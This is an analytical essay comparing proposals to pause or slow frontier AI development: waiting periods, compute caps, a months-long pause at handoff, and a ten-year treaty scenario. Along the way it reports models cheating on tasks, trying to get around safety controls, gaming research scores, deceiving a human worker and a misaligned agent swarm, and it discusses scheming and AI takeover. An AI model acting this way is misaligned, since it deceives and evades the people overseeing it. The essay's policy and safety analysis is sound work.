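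It is hard to know when to begin a surgical pause. Tegmark compared AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff "covered in thick fog". A developer that waits for the most informative model may train a dangerous one by mistake, and nobody knows exactly how far behind its rivals are. Supporters of a surgical pause accept this and recommend stopping earlier, and for less time, than would be ideal, to leave a wide margin for error on both counts.

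Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately, and the pause would cover chips and algorithms as well as training. He had changed his mind over the previous few years because researchers could now learn a huge amount from existing models, and because he could no longer rule out that a modestly larger one would be catastrophic. He thought a pause became useful once both were true.

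Karnofsky would have ended the pause when developers could show how to advance somewhat further at negligible risk, then paused again before they went beyond that point. He thought this cycle of pauses and small advances might take decades. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that governments were likely to adopt. He would probably have welcomed a US law that stopped larger training runs until scientists could put limits on the risk, even without an international agreement. He opposed a poorly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel, because development could then speed up to a faster pace than if nobody had paused.

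As a compromise, Karnofsky favoured having companies commit in advance to stop if a model became dangerous before they had adequate protections. People who disagreed about whether AI was already dangerous might still agree on what would make it dangerous. He said that such commitments could not replace regulation. He also noted that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

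Amodei now argues for slowing down, but he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the risks of later systems. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

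Amodei was running one of the companies the letter asked to stop, and his account of 2023 is too dismissive. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ mentions a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. But he is right that the evidence has improved. Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread through networks of hundreds of agents, needed models that could work as agents. So did the OpenAI incident, which showed collective misbehaviour that nobody could have found by studying GPT-4 in a chat window. Researchers in 2023 had plenty to do, but much of it concerned failures that were easier to see and less dangerous than the ones they most needed to understand.

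A month of research also produces more now. McAleese's figures imply about 700 technical researchers in late 2026. If their work is sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 7, as in Tadepalli's comparison, a six-month pause starting now would yield about 450 or 2,450 researcher-years. The same pause in 2023 would have yielded between a third and a sixteenth as much, before counting the better evidence available now.

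This comparison leaves out one advantage of an early pause. If the pause delayed every later model by six months, the field would have six more months to grow before each one arrived. At 21% growth a year, there would be about 10% more researchers at every later point, including the most productive stage. The gain would disappear if developers caught up once the pause ended, as Mowshowitz expected.

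## Anthropic's proposal to slow development by a year or two

In a September 2026 essay, his first on slowing down, Amodei asks for an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability". He aims to reduce the risk greatly, which is a more modest goal than solving alignment.

Part of his reason is that he expects serious damage soon. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months of the essay's date, or between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

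*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises the four uses Amodei names for the extra time. The first, "operational excellence", covers monitoring AI agents, isolating them from other systems, and removing faults from training tasks and data. The second and third are training models to behave well and interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model. The fourth is a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at looking aligned while hiding problems.

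An experiment at Anthropic that Ball describes suggests how much the first item could matter. Researchers trained a model on 80 kinds of task that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. When they then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write, it tried to get around its safety controls in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. Before this training, the figures were 0% and 2%. Developers know how to fix faulty tasks once they find them, so a year could help a lot with this problem. Nobody knows how long it would take to make interpretability good enough to reveal a superintelligence's goals.

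Amodei proposes three steps to gain the time: companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

### The waiting period

Amodei made the idea of a speed limit more concrete on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements. Three concern risk assessments, mandatory testing and the outside evaluators. Another would block companies from training or using models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. The remaining one is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones.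 It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without people intervening in it or understanding it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him comparing the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

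Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security researchers can still use the new model during those two weeks. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data) for its next model from November until at least January. It plans to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. That is a large shift for Anthropic, where McAleese counted 40 full-time technical safety staff in 2025.

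In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) works out some of the further detail a law would need. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model it wanted to use. It would then have to wait, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The rule would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't escape it by advancing in small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter a model already causing damage.

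Wang would let developers keep training a model while it waited. A rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Algorithms would also keep improving during the stop, which could lead to a jump in capabilities when training resumed.

Enforcement would require auditors to know what a company's chips are doing. A developer could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden research on unmonitored computers, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

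### Why a wait slows progress

During a waiting period, the company continues its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so each wait delays the research by less than the wait's full length.

Suppose that developing each new model takes as much research as an unaided team could do in 12 months. A company has been using a model that makes its research four times as fast, and has just finished one that makes it six times as fast. If it can use the new model immediately, it finishes the next one in two months (12 ÷ 6). If a rule makes it wait two months before switching, it completes 8 of the 12 months' worth of work at the old speed during the wait. It then does the remaining 4 in about 20 days with the new model, so it finishes about 20 days later than it would have without the rule.

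As long as the wait ends before the next model is finished, the loss for one model is:

time lost = wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and by 12 days if it raises the speed by only a quarter.

These losses add up, because a model that is finished late also starts helping with its successor late, and then has its own wait. If each later model in the example makes research another 1.5 times as fast, the company would finish its next three models after 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 months without the rule, and after 2.7, 4.7 and 6.0 months with it. The delay grows from about 20 days to almost two months. If models were finished faster than the waits ended, researchers would end up using a model two or three versions behind the newest one.

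When models improve continuously and the wait is short, the total comes to roughly:

total delay = wait × ln(final research speed / starting research speed)

If AI made research ten times faster between the start of the rule and the arrival of superintelligence, the formula would give a delay of 32 days for a 14-day wait and 138 days for a 60-day wait. It overstates the effect of long waits because a long wait slows the arrival of new models, which narrows the gap between the newest model and the one researchers are allowed to use.

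### How much delay the proposals would cause

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The project published its own estimates a day earlier. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) looked at two earlier milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

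| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

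The last column can't be compared directly with the other two because the milestones differ. Delay accumulates with each generation of models, so the same wait delays a later milestone by more. The rough agreement between the two analyses isn't independent confirmation, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that modelling is wrong about how AI research speeds up, both analyses will be wrong in similar ways.

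In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) adapted the project's model to treat one research skill separately: judging whether a better test score will translate into real usefulness. When he assumed AI improves at this skill as fast as the project assumes it improves at research judgement in general, the model's date for AI that outperforms top experts was June 2027, close to the project's own median of July. When he assumed a sixth of that rate, the date moved to February 2029. Changing this one assumption moved the date by 20 months, several times the effect of a 60-day wait.

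Anthropic's pretraining delay has even less effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can begin with better methods, which is much the same objection Mowshowitz made to the 2023 letter. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work, but it adds hardly any time for alignment.

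All these delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year before superintelligence, and a 14-day wait about a tenth. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain an extra year or two. They are clearly right about the waiting period at its initial length, but the agency could extend it, and the power to block unsafe models might cause longer delays. Nobody can estimate those delays without knowing where the thresholds would be and how strictly the government would apply them.

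### A wait long enough to gain a year

If delays grew in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's result for 60 days would imply that delaying superintelligence by a year requires a wait of about 174 days, or nearly six months. Lifland's figures imply a wait of about seven months to delay the automation of white-collar work by a year, and 12 to 18 months to delay the automation of AI research by a year. A two-year delay would require twice the wait in each case.

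The AI Futures Project had already suggested a rule of roughly this size. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training "perhaps 9 months" earlier. The rule is meant to slow progress and to delay the point when an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself instead of to people. Scaled up in the same way, a nine-month lag would delay white-collar automation by about 15 months and superintelligence by about 19, which is within Amodei's target.

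The true delay may not be proportional to the length of the wait. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as their 14-day wait, but the delay it causes is only 3.4 times as long. If AI able to do nearly all white-collar work is only seven months away, a six-month wait would also mean that companies did most of the remaining research with existing models. Once a wait covers all of that research, making it longer would not delay the milestone further.

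The nine-month rule could also have a large initial effect that simple scaling leaves out. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models it has yet to finish, so its researchers can keep using the ones they have. Under the nine-month rule, companies would have to go back to using older models. If it began in January 2027, the newest model they could use for AI research would date from about April 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei says began that summer.

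Limiting the computing power a company uses for capability research can also slow it down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping this research at 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid recursive self-improvement, by a year. Capability research takes 64% of computing power in their example allocation, so the cap would cut it by about three quarters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider such caps about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect over the long term.

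### Whether a year or two would be enough

In the main example of Cotton-Barratt's model, one extra year gives 2,000 unaided researchers a 5% chance of solving alignment, and two years give them about 9%. If AI made them ten times as productive, the chances would be 23% and 32%. A 60-day wait, which gains 126 days, would give them a 2% chance without AI and a 13% chance with it.

Anthropic's proposed waiting period exempts safety work, so counting only the extra days undervalues it. During the wait, alignment researchers can use the new model while capability researchers are limited to the old one. With a 60-day wait and a new model every four months, alignment researchers would have the better model about half the time.

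More alignment research might reduce the danger even without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Capabilities still arrive on the same dates. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by no more than one further percentage point. But the regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is only weak evidence about a slowdown of many years.

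Amodei's confidence rests on his view that developers can change the probability of people losing control of a model. He says that probability depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build AI first.

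In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse through mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example.

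Good choices may take longer than a year or two to carry out, even if Amodei is right that the risk depends on people's choices. Developers could quickly put in place better isolation and monitoring, which might well have prevented the OpenAI incident. But overseeing a system whose work people can't understand is a research problem that Hubinger thinks may be as large as the Apollo program. Dearnaley guesses that 40,000–90,000 researcher-years of work remain. For 2,000 researchers to finish that in two years, AI would have to make them 10 to 23 times as productive, and few of the steps could be ones that had to be done in sequence.

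Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how low the risk must be. A delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei claimed in September, and still leave far more than Lifland would accept. For example, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would be a great improvement, but 5% would still not be a very small risk. Amodei's claim in November that the risk can be made very small is much harder to reconcile with so short a delay.

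Olle Häggström objects to slowing down instead of stopping. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop the car. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would lead to a system nobody could stop. If all progress halted for 14 days after each generation, people would gain 84 days. That is more than double Gould and Bostock's 37 days, because their model lets research continue during the wait.

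The comparison with driving leaves out the research that people could do in the extra time. Slowing down would help if it let them locate the edge before they reached it. They would have little chance of doing that in an extra 37 days and a better chance in two years, though they would still be moving towards the edge.

Häggström also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whether or not its competitors do, since a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh's report on Amodei's essay. If Anthropic alone waited 60 to 90 days after each model, a rival could overtake it and reach superintelligence at nearly the same date as it would have been reached without the wait, while Anthropic's own models would be delayed by months.

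## Pausing for months once AI can do the research

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and any lead it uses up early won't be available later. One proposal is to keep building until AI can do alignment research itself, then stop and use the remaining months of the lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for a handoff. This is a more detailed version of Alexander's surgical pause, and much of the detail comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

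*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and therefore in how much lead time developers can devote to safety.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
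| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that otherwise does little | little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI systems seize power from people range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time. In a world that could carry out Plan A, governments would also be cooperating, paying for far more safety research and making AI advance gradually, all of which might lower the risk. The 68-point difference therefore doesn't show that each year of a ten-year delay would lower the risk by about seven points.

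Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt thinks that, given how likely each situation is, people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D. Plan C needs only a company willing to give up most of its lead, not a treaty or new law.

### When to stop

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project later wrote what they describe as a very rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C. They assume a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and would accept a costly delay of several months.

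Their roadmap has four phases. In the first, the company prepares until AI triples the effective labour of its AI researchers. In the second, AI can speed up safety work a lot but is also capable enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. The third phase is the pause, which ends at the handoff. In the fourth, AI systems run the project.

The pause should normally start with the least capable AI that could take over both AI research and technical safety research if it were aligned. This threshold depends only on ability, so the company may well reach it with a model it doesn't trust. It then has until the pause ends to turn that model into one it can trust.

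Greenblatt and Larsen prefer a late pause because more capable AI does more safety research per month, and because researchers can study systems very similar to the ones that will take charge. If AI doubles the speed of research, a six-month pause yields a year's worth. If AI makes research ten times faster, the same pause yields five years' worth. At double speed, the company would need a lead of two and a half years to do that much. The argument assumes that the danger is fairly low before the threshold compared with after it.

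They would stop earlier if the company couldn't safely contain models that capable, or if it had a large enough lead to pause twice. Poor security is another reason to stop earlier. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down, because the rivals slow down too.

The company could also keep going past the threshold to speed up research further, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this would usually help. They expect human understanding to limit the pace by then, so a more capable AI's work would still have to wait for people to check it.

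At the handoff, the AI systems must be inside Redwood Research's Basin of Good Deference. Greenblatt and Larsen's best guess is that this requires AI that generally follows human instructions, doesn't resist correction, and is good at open-ended research whose results are hard to check. They most expect the research ability to be missing. The company also needs evidence that the AI meets these requirements, and its tests provide little evidence if the AI is behaving well only to pass them.

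It also needs some lead left over after the pause, because the AI systems still have to align their successors while rivals catch up. If this work takes about a month, as Redwood Research guesses, a lead of two to nine months leaves one to eight months for the pause.

Greenblatt and Larsen concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, since the company would have too little time and would sometimes have to proceed without knowing how large the risk was. They expect real companies to do worse, probably racing past the threshold and then insisting on keeping people in charge for too long, until AI is making the decisions even though no one chose to let it.

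The company could use some of its AI labour to gain more time, for instance by developing ways for countries to verify an agreement or demonstrating the dangers to governments. It could also stop for good, let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse and rivals might not apply the research properly. Whole brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain) is another option, but it would take years that the company doesn't have.

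### How much research fits into six months

Six months at ten times the normal speed equals five years of ordinary research, meaning what the same staff would do without AI, but only if AI speeds up every part of the work. If it speeds up only some of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u) / s)

Here u is the share of the work that AI can't speed up, and s is the speed-up for everything else. If a fifth of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes ten times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. A six-month pause would then yield less than two years of ordinary research.

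The table gives the years of ordinary research that fit into a six-month pause.

| Share of work AI can't speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 50 | no limit |
| 5% | 3.4 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a fifth of the work still proceeds at its old speed, making the AI another ten times faster adds only about seven months' worth of research. A company would then gain more by reducing that fifth than by building a better model.

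Human checking could slow the research. If 200 people can each check one substantial result a week, they will check 5,200 in six months, whether the AI systems produce 10,000 or a million. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. An experiment that has to run for eight months to show whether a model's behaviour drifts won't fit into a six-month pause.

Computing power is another limit. To analyse AI research, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

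rate of research = √(labour × computing power)

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes research only 3.2 times as fast, so six months yield about 19 months' worth of research. A pause could relax this limit, because the company would no longer need its chips for capability research. If alignment researchers got ten times their usual computing power as well as ten times the labour, their research would go ten times as fast.

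The recent acceleration of AI research gives some reason to think that computing power isn't a strict limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the strongest versions of the view that progress is bottlenecked by computing power. He adds that it could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always considered more plausible.

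Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough idea of how these differences affect the chance of success. Suppose the pausing company assigns 2,000 people to alignment, and a handoff needs at most 500,000 researcher-years of work, of which people have done 5,000. Six months at the full tenfold speed-up would give a 24% chance of success. If a fifth of the work stayed at its old speed, the chance would be 12%. The estimate treats AI as multiplying the output of human staff, which makes less sense once AI does nearly everything.

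### How much AI speeds up research today

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

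The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

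A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. Training computation isn't growing any faster than before, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. If training computation supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

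Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's square-root model, the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 in algorithms requires 4 to 9 in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates that the labour speed-up is perhaps 10 today, though she calls this very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

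Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. They think, read and write ten times as fast, but experiments take as long as before. This speed-up is more useful than hiring nine extra people for every researcher.

Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that this much extra code implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic has also asked staff how much faster they work, but METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample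 and its framing, and had found in its own research that people answer such questions badly.

Recent forecasts of the speed-up have nevertheless been too low. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold labour speed-up very unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

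If Cotra is right, Anthropic is well past the threefold speed-up at which the roadmap's preparation phase ends. But it doesn't seem to have reached the level at which Greenblatt and Larsen would pause. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

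A company could easily miss the right moment to stop. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, while Cotra thinks, based on METR's evidence, that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company that leads by four months and keeps one of them for after the handoff has three months to pause, and it loses two of those if it recognises the threshold two months late.

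All these figures describe research on making AI more capable, and alignment research may not speed up as much. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, which found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability, similarly warns about tasks whose results are harder to verify. Outsiders also don't know how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety. METR planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

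### Experiments in which AI did alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could do a piece of alignment research from start to finish. The problem was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability.

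Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over and reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder reports that each copy had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction and access to a shared forum.

This doesn't mean that the AI systems were several times as good as the people, because they also worked for much longer. They put in 800 hours in total, or about 100 eight-hour days, compared with the researchers' 14. But each agent cost only $22 an hour, including the experiments. At that price, 1,000 agents could do this kind of work nonstop through a six-month pause for about $96 million, and would put in as many hours as roughly 2,200 people do in a year.

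According to The Decoder, the improvement vanished in production. Anthropic also reports in its technical account that the agents sometimes raised their scores by cheating in ways nobody had anticipated. It concludes that AI can already do research whose results a computer can grade, and that the main bottleneck is now designing measures that agents can work towards without exploiting flaws in them.

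In a later, broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment problems to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and improved the method based on the scores.

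The best methods greatly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best. But each researcher had at most eight hours, which is very little for research. The agents also did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, which is perhaps more telling.

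The second experiment is better evidence for a short pause than the first, because the fixes carried over to conditions the agents hadn't trained for. But people had already identified all ten problems and built the benchmarks for them. Before a handoff, researchers would also have to find failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

AI may be weaker at producing new ideas than at finding mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. They were also fairly honest about their own errors. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publication.

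### The comparison with mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis stood unproved for 167 years before AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The proof is good evidence that AI can find long, difficult arguments that generations of experts missed, and it counts against treating the scarcity of new ideas in Maier's study as a lasting limit. It does not by itself show that AI could do decades of alignment research in a few months.

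But it was a proof, and the program Lean can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the author or even understand the argument. Nothing comparable exists for a claim such as "this training method will keep an AI honest once it is more capable than any person", so even the best reviewers could believe a wrong answer for years. Mathematicians also knew from the start exactly what they had to prove, whereas alignment researchers are often still looking for the right question.

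The AI's motives matter too. A misaligned AI doing alignment research could recommend a method that gives later systems its own goals, whereas Lean, a proof checker, would reject a misaligned mathematician's false proof. Even without bad intentions, an AI trained to please its reviewers may produce work that looks better than it is. In either case, working faster makes the problem worse, because plausible errors accumulate faster than people can find them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective benchmarks, citing an argument that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgement can miss mistakes.

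One reply is to make more of alignment measurable, as both experiments did. This works for problems that people already understand well enough to test for, and Chen's results suggest that AI could solve many of those within months. For the rest, somebody has to decide whether a good score means that a system is safe, and the cheating in the April experiment shows how easily a good score can be misleading.

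Another approach is to have AI work first on the supervision problem. Researchers can grade that work today by using strong models on questions whose answers they already know. Anthropic argues that a general solution would let people supervise research that they can't grade directly. The April result disappeared in production, which suggests that such a solution is still some way off.

Greenblatt and Larsen propose separating dishonesty from incompetence. If researchers can first rule out scheming, ordinary tests become informative again, even about work that is hard to check. For instance, experts could ask an AI about research they have finished but not published, or train a model on data that omits certain ideas and see whether it rediscovers them. But to rule out scheming, they would rely heavily on experiments with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to scheme, and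 these may not resemble models that learn to scheme by themselves.

AI could also check the work of other AI, which Maier's agents did well when they could run the code. These checks would be less reliable for arguments that no code can test, particularly if the reviewers are copies of the AI that wrote the argument and share its blind spots.

These replies are fairly convincing for the engineering that a handoff requires, such as fixing known failures and testing the fixes widely. They are much less convincing for the final judgement that an AI which passes every test should be put in charge, which people have to make at human speed. If such judgements make up half of the work, a six-month pause can't fit more than a year's worth of ordinary research, however fast the AI becomes.

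## The ten-year slowdown in AI 2040

Judgements that people have to make at human speed fit more easily into years than months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of how the world might get those years. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A, a name that Greenblatt, one of its six authors, had already used for a similar situation.

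When they announced the scenario in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". That description applies only to carrying out the plan, since they do predict the effects that would follow. They assume that the American government acts wisely, but they have China act as they think it really would. They give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

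### When AI may advance and when it must stop

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its schedule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The table adds details from Kokotajlo's interview and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

| Period | Limit on capability | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | None | AI agents improve but still need people to manage them. AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. |
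| 2029 to the early 2030s | No new training runs | The two countries declare their chips, install monitoring equipment and negotiate rules for resuming. |
| Early 2030s | A ceiling that both countries raise together | Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | A hold at the level of top human experts | AI systems do alignment research in vast numbers. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. |
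| About 2040 | The hold ends | People hand some powers of government to AI, and superintelligence follows. |

Plan A is a pause, then a slowdown, then a second pause. During the slowdown, the two governments discourage new algorithms, so most progress comes from more computing power, which inspectors can measure.

The second pause matters most for alignment. AI 2040 projects that, without an agreement, only two months would pass between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence. Plan A stretches that to about five years, or 30 times as long. Alexander says in one place that the pause would give people about ten years to solve alignment, but a pause from the mid-2030s to around 2040 would last about half that.

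The hold lasts until people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, rather than until a set date. People then give AI the final say over a few dangerous powers, while elected leaders and other rulers continue to decide policy. For example, an AI in control of nuclear missiles could refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup.

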